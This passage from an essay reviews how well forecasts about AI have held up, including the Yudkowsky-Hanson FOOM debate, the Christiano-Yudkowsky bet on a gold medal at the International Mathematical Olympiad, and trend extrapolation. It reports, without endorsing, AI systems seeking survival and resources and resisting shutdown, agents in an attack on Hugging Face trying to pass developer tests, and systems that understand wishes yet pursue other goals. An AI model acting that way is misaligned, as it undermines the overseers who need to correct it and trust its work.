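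Yudkowsky's evidence for the inside view was historical. Some people had foreseen something like the internet by thinking about what computers could do, and he thought they had done better than anyone who assumed that what has never happened never will, though they should have been less certain. A sceptic asked for evidence that the weak inside view does much better than chance. Another participant proposed listing topics and dates, recording what each style of reasoning suggested at the time, and checking who was right. Nobody in the discussion had such a list, and without one we mostly remember the visionaries who succeeded. If 200 people made bold forecasts and five were right, a history of those five would make bold forecasting look reliable.

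Hanson's rule at least offers a way to establish trust in a theory, but it is little help when no tested idea covers the case. The weak inside view does apply to such cases, but its forecasts lack dates and quantities, which makes them very hard to refute.

### What a deep theory should have predicted

In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said his views about goals and planning rest on a deep theory, and Ngo asked what that theory had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered by comparing it with established theories, which people confidently apply to cases they haven't examined in detail.

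A theory can justify confidence about an outcome without predicting the details. For example, an engineer who understands thermodynamics can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the part that fails. The prediction is coarse, but it rules out what the inventor expects to happen. If capable agents obey similar laws, someone who knows those laws could reject a plan for a safe AI system before knowing exactly what would go wrong.

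The comparison explains what a deep theory of intelligence would be like, but it doesn't show that we have one. Thermodynamics has survived many attempts to build machines that would violate it. Evolutionary theory has also made successful predictions. Palaeontologists looking for a fish with some of the features of land animals chose rocks of the right age in Arctic Canada, and found one in 2004. Ngo was asking for something comparable from a theory of intelligence.

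Yudkowsky could reply that a theory about what can't happen will have few striking successes, because its predictions succeed when something doesn't happen. But such a theory can still make predictions that turn out to be false. One was that superhuman skill leaves no mistakes for people to exploit, which failed in Go when people found such mistakes in the superhuman program KataGo. The best candidate for a success is probably Omohundro's 2008 forecast that AI systems would seek survival and resources, which later tests confirmed for some models under some instructions.

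### Fast, local progress

Yudkowsky's best-known forecast in the debate was that AI would "go FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) quotes him as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI, where "fast" meant weeks or hours. He expected the resulting system to be far smarter than anything else and able to quickly make technological advances that would take humans decades.

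Yudkowsky also imagined it beginning with "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed from someone else. A small team would find some deep new insights, combine them with published research and write a program smart enough to reprogram itself. When Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky replied that this was right only for the period after the AI had nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom. He thought bringing the AI to the critical point might take some years.

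The leading AI systems come from companies that train them with huge amounts of data and computing power, rather than from a project in a basement. No project has left the others behind so far. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad within days of each other. AI systems have also come into wide use without any of them first taking over the world.

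The prediction of a sudden jump is harder to grade because Yudkowsky said only that it would happen "at some point". No AI system had made such a jump by October 2026, but one could still come when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) and thought that the prediction of an abrupt jump from a small amount of code and computing power was very likely to fail. The part about computing power already looks wrong, and a jump that depended on giant data centres would not make it right.

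Garfinkel also examined Yudkowsky's reasons for the forecast. Yudkowsky had argued that a human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, that the brain's design doesn't look very complicated next to a computer operating system, and that a small change in design separates humans from chimpanzees. Garfinkel replied that even if a human-level system needs fewer than ten million lines of code, computing power could still limit progress, because a short program can require a lot of computation. He thought the forecast owed a lot to the AI research of the time, when people expected to improve AI by writing better programs rather than by training larger ones. If so, the forecast's failure counts mainly against that expectation, since a theory of how intelligent agents pursue goals doesn't predict how much computing power it takes to build one.

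Hanson had argued that computing power and "content", meaning accumulated knowledge, mattered more than insights about design. That was closer to what happened, but he was wrong about how machines would get the content. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand until the system had enough to start learning by itself. Cyc now looks like a dead end, while language models picked up far more knowledge from ordinary text.

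*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched the whole debate for predictions that could be checked against later evidence. It concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, though weighing the topics differently could put the two level or Hanson far ahead. The comments show how much the scoring depends on interpretation. Hanson had expected AI systems to share what they learned fairly easily, and the review counted this in his favor because developers can reuse parts of one network in another and sometimes merge two networks by averaging their parameters. A commenter counted the same prediction in Yudkowsky's favor because companies mostly train each new system from scratch. Another noted that averaging works only for networks that began their training together.

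The commenters also disagreed about computing power. One imagined sending either modern AI chips or modern research back to 2008, and thought the research would have helped more. With the right algorithms, the commenter argued, people could have got far on 2008 hardware, or bought and built more once they knew what to run on it. This is a reasonable defence of the importance of ideas, but it is only a thought experiment, and the leading systems that people built used enormous computing power. Another commenter compared the two debaters to astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that later readers will interpret as correct. If people still argue about whether a statement came true after its deadline has passed, it may never have been a forecast.

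### Understanding what people mean

In a 2007 essay about the hidden complexity of wishes, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and the device causes an explosion that throws her out. Any short description of what we want leaves out things we care about, so a powerful system that pursues the description could do terrible harm.

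Critics have read this and similar writing as a forecast that AI systems would become dangerous before they could understand human intentions. If it was, the forecast was wrong, because language models understood ordinary requests, including much that people leave unsaid, years before anyone feared that the models then available could overpower humanity. GPT-4o's sensible answer about curing cancer is a typical example.

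Yudkowsky rejects this reading. He says that, if asked at the time, he would have said a superintelligence would be very good at predicting what humans write. The danger he described came from a system that understands people and pursues something else. He admits that he didn't expect GPT-4, and explains that the intermediate steps are harder to predict than the endpoint. Because nobody foresaw a system like it, he hadn't worded his explanations to prevent the misunderstanding.

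This defence is plausible, since the wish-granting device has no understanding to measure and the argument is about what the device pursues. But if his theory left open whether understanding or danger would come first, the order in which they came is not evidence for it. That order matters a great deal to developers, who can now give instructions in plain language. The understanding came from training on human text, an engineering choice that no theory of agents required.

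The claim that a system can understand people's wishes and still act against them has fared better, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. But the agents in that attack were mostly trying to pass tests that developers had set them, so the incident is weaker evidence that training gives AI systems alien goals of their own.

One critic summed up the remaining dispute in an imagined exchange. The critic says that a theory predicting that developers can't train AI systems to do limited, harmless tasks must be wrong somewhere, because developers do it every day. The defender answers that such training will fail once the systems are powerful enough. The defender may be right, but a forecaster who gives this answer should also say what we would see shortly before the failure. Otherwise, nobody will be able to test the theory until it is too late to use the result.

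### The mathematical olympiad

The clearest forecast in this history came from a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects smoother progress. In November 2021 they tried to settle it by estimating the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

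In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. A prediction market on the question, open since the bet began, resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

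Christiano had explained in advance how to score it. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so its occurrence doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

This is one bit of evidence, or a factor of two. Someone who had trusted both men equally would now, on this evidence alone, trust Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. A commenter thought a doubling was far too much to conclude from one question that neither man had thought much about, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's opinion of them very little.

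Both men had thought the event unlikely, and other people forecast it better. The table gives each forecaster's surprise in bits, where lower is better. The number of bits is how many times you would have to halve 100% to reach the probability they gave.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |
| A commenter who said it was "just an intuition" | 30% | 1.7 |
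| The prediction market after an early trade | 40% | 1.3 |

Another commenter guessed at the time that most people who worked in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. A former medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that existing programs could probably already solve most of the geometry problems, and that in a lucky year the remaining problems might suit a machine.

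Yudkowsky did not derive his 16% from a theory of intelligence. He gave it as a minimum and said he would need to look into the question before naming a higher figure. Christiano had also written beforehand that the result would provide little evidence about deep facts of intelligence, because the two men favoured similar methods for proving theorems. He added that it would not test trend extrapolation either, since there was hardly any trend to extend. He accepted that a gold medal would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. The result supports that view, but accepting the view makes it harder to forecast the next milestone.

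Christiano had also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. So he thought the event was quite strong evidence about the speed of progress, even though the bet was a poor test of either man's theory.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a similar risk. They found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the world ended in the way Yudkowsky imagined. Yudkowsky did name events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year. None of them had happened by late 2026, but Christiano hadn't expected them so soon.

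### Selective memory

Garfinkel's review also covers forecasts from before the debate with Hanson. In 1999 Yudkowsky, who was about 20, guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought people were virtually certain to misuse it. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither technology arrived by the dates he gave.

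These misses are better evidence about Yudkowsky as a forecaster than about theories of intelligence. He based the nanotechnology forecast on news from chemistry and microscopy. His AI forecast depended on his own design for a mind, and Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that built on it. But in both cases he reasoned from causes to a dramatic outcome, as the weak inside view does, and added dates, which that view is supposed to leave out. A record of inside views would have to include both forecasts alongside those of the people who foresaw the internet.

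Garfinkel admitted that he had picked bad examples and that a full survey would give a better impression, but the replies raised other objections too. One pointed out that Yudkowsky, later in the 2001 passage, called his forecast "only a guess", dependent on funding. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel had also complained that Yudkowsky never seemed to take his mistakes into account, but in a 2021 essay Yudkowsky quotes one of his own 1999 forecasts and treats it as plainly wrong. As another reply noted, disowning a forecast doesn't remove it from the record, though it does matter whether the forecaster learned anything.

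After reading the replies, Garfinkel wrote that he had not properly supported his main conclusion, that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of other informed people. He said he might drop one of his examples, Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments, because he had not considered a more favourable reading. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

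Yudkowsky's defenders have been selective as well. One said that the success of simple, general networks with huge computing power was close to what Yudkowsky had expected. This fits his emphasis on general methods but leaves out his scenario of a small team building advanced AI in a basement. Yudkowsky himself has said that his predictions held up better than Hanson's. Checking that claim requires agreement on which statements to count, and each side can choose the ones that suit it.

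The same defender counted it in Yudkowsky's favour that so many researchers now share his concern about AI. Garfinkel replied that a forecast may still have been badly overconfident even if people later move towards it. He imagined someone who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Most people raised their own estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine, but those estimates stayed much nearer to 0% than to 50%.

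Ngo, who had pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions the year before, defended him in this discussion. He argued that anyone who says something original will have a mixed record, and that people who seem more reliable often have no record because they never made a large claim. He thought we should look to pioneers for ideas to consider, and that their exact probabilities matter much less. Rohin Shah disagreed, because people need the probabilities to make decisions now. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 99.99%, work to prevent a deadly pandemic would matter in only one future in 10,000, whereas a chance below 50% would reduce its value by less than half. Ngo's point is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but it doesn't make Yudkowsky's probabilities any better calibrated.

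### Extending a measured trend

The main alternative to forecasting from theory is to extrapolate a measured trend. The engineer Gordon Moore did this in 1965, when he noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He extended that trend, which required no theory of what people would do with the chips, and predicted about 65,000 components by 1975, roughly a thousand times as many as in 1965. Chips came close to that figure. He then slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years, which held approximately for decades.

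The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power to make a more ambitious forecast. In *Mind Children* (1988), he projected human-level AI for about 2010. Before that date, supercomputers reached the speed he thought a brain required, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. The forecast failed because Moravec had also assumed that sufficient speed would soon lead to the necessary software.

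A trend can also be a useful check on a causal explanation. When Yudkowsky predicted nanotechnology by 2010, he knew of a trend graph projecting that people would be able to manipulate materials at the scale of atoms around 2035. He set it aside because recent breakthroughs seemed to have overtaken it. The graph's date has not arrived yet, but it has already proved a better guide than his guess.

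One critic of Christiano's trend-based approach pointed out that after any event, someone can find a measure on which it lies close to a straight line. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the public saw a sudden leap. AlphaGo's developers could have drawn a graph of steady improvement, but outsiders didn't have the data. A trend-based forecast deserves credit only if the forecaster chose the measure beforehand and had access to the data.

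When a quantity has a good record of past measurements, forecasters can use its trend to predict how much it will change and how soon, which theories of agents almost never allow. For example, no theorem about power gives the year in which an AI system will be able to do a month's work by itself. A forecast from a trend is also easy to refute, because the next measurement may contradict it.

Forecasters can't use trends to predict events that have not begun to happen. In 2008 there were no measurements of AI systems resisting shutdown, and a forecaster who extended the existing record would have predicted that they never would. Omohundro predicted the direction of the behaviour by reasoning about what an agent's goals give it reason to do, but he couldn't say how often it would occur or in which models.

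Theory can also show that a trend must end. If spending on computing for AI began at $100 billion and kept growing at the 2.5 times a year that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would exceed the world's entire economic output within nine years. So the growth has to slow, unless AI makes the economy grow extraordinarily fast. We can work this out with simple accounting, but we can't work out which year the slowdown will start.

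Over short periods, the two methods often lead to the same forecast. In his discussions with Christiano, Yudkowsky said both of them would predict the near future by extending straight trend lines where they had them. He expected business as usual until the world began to end sharply, while Christiano expected smooth growth to continue all the way through. As long as those trends hold, new measurements fit both views about equally well.
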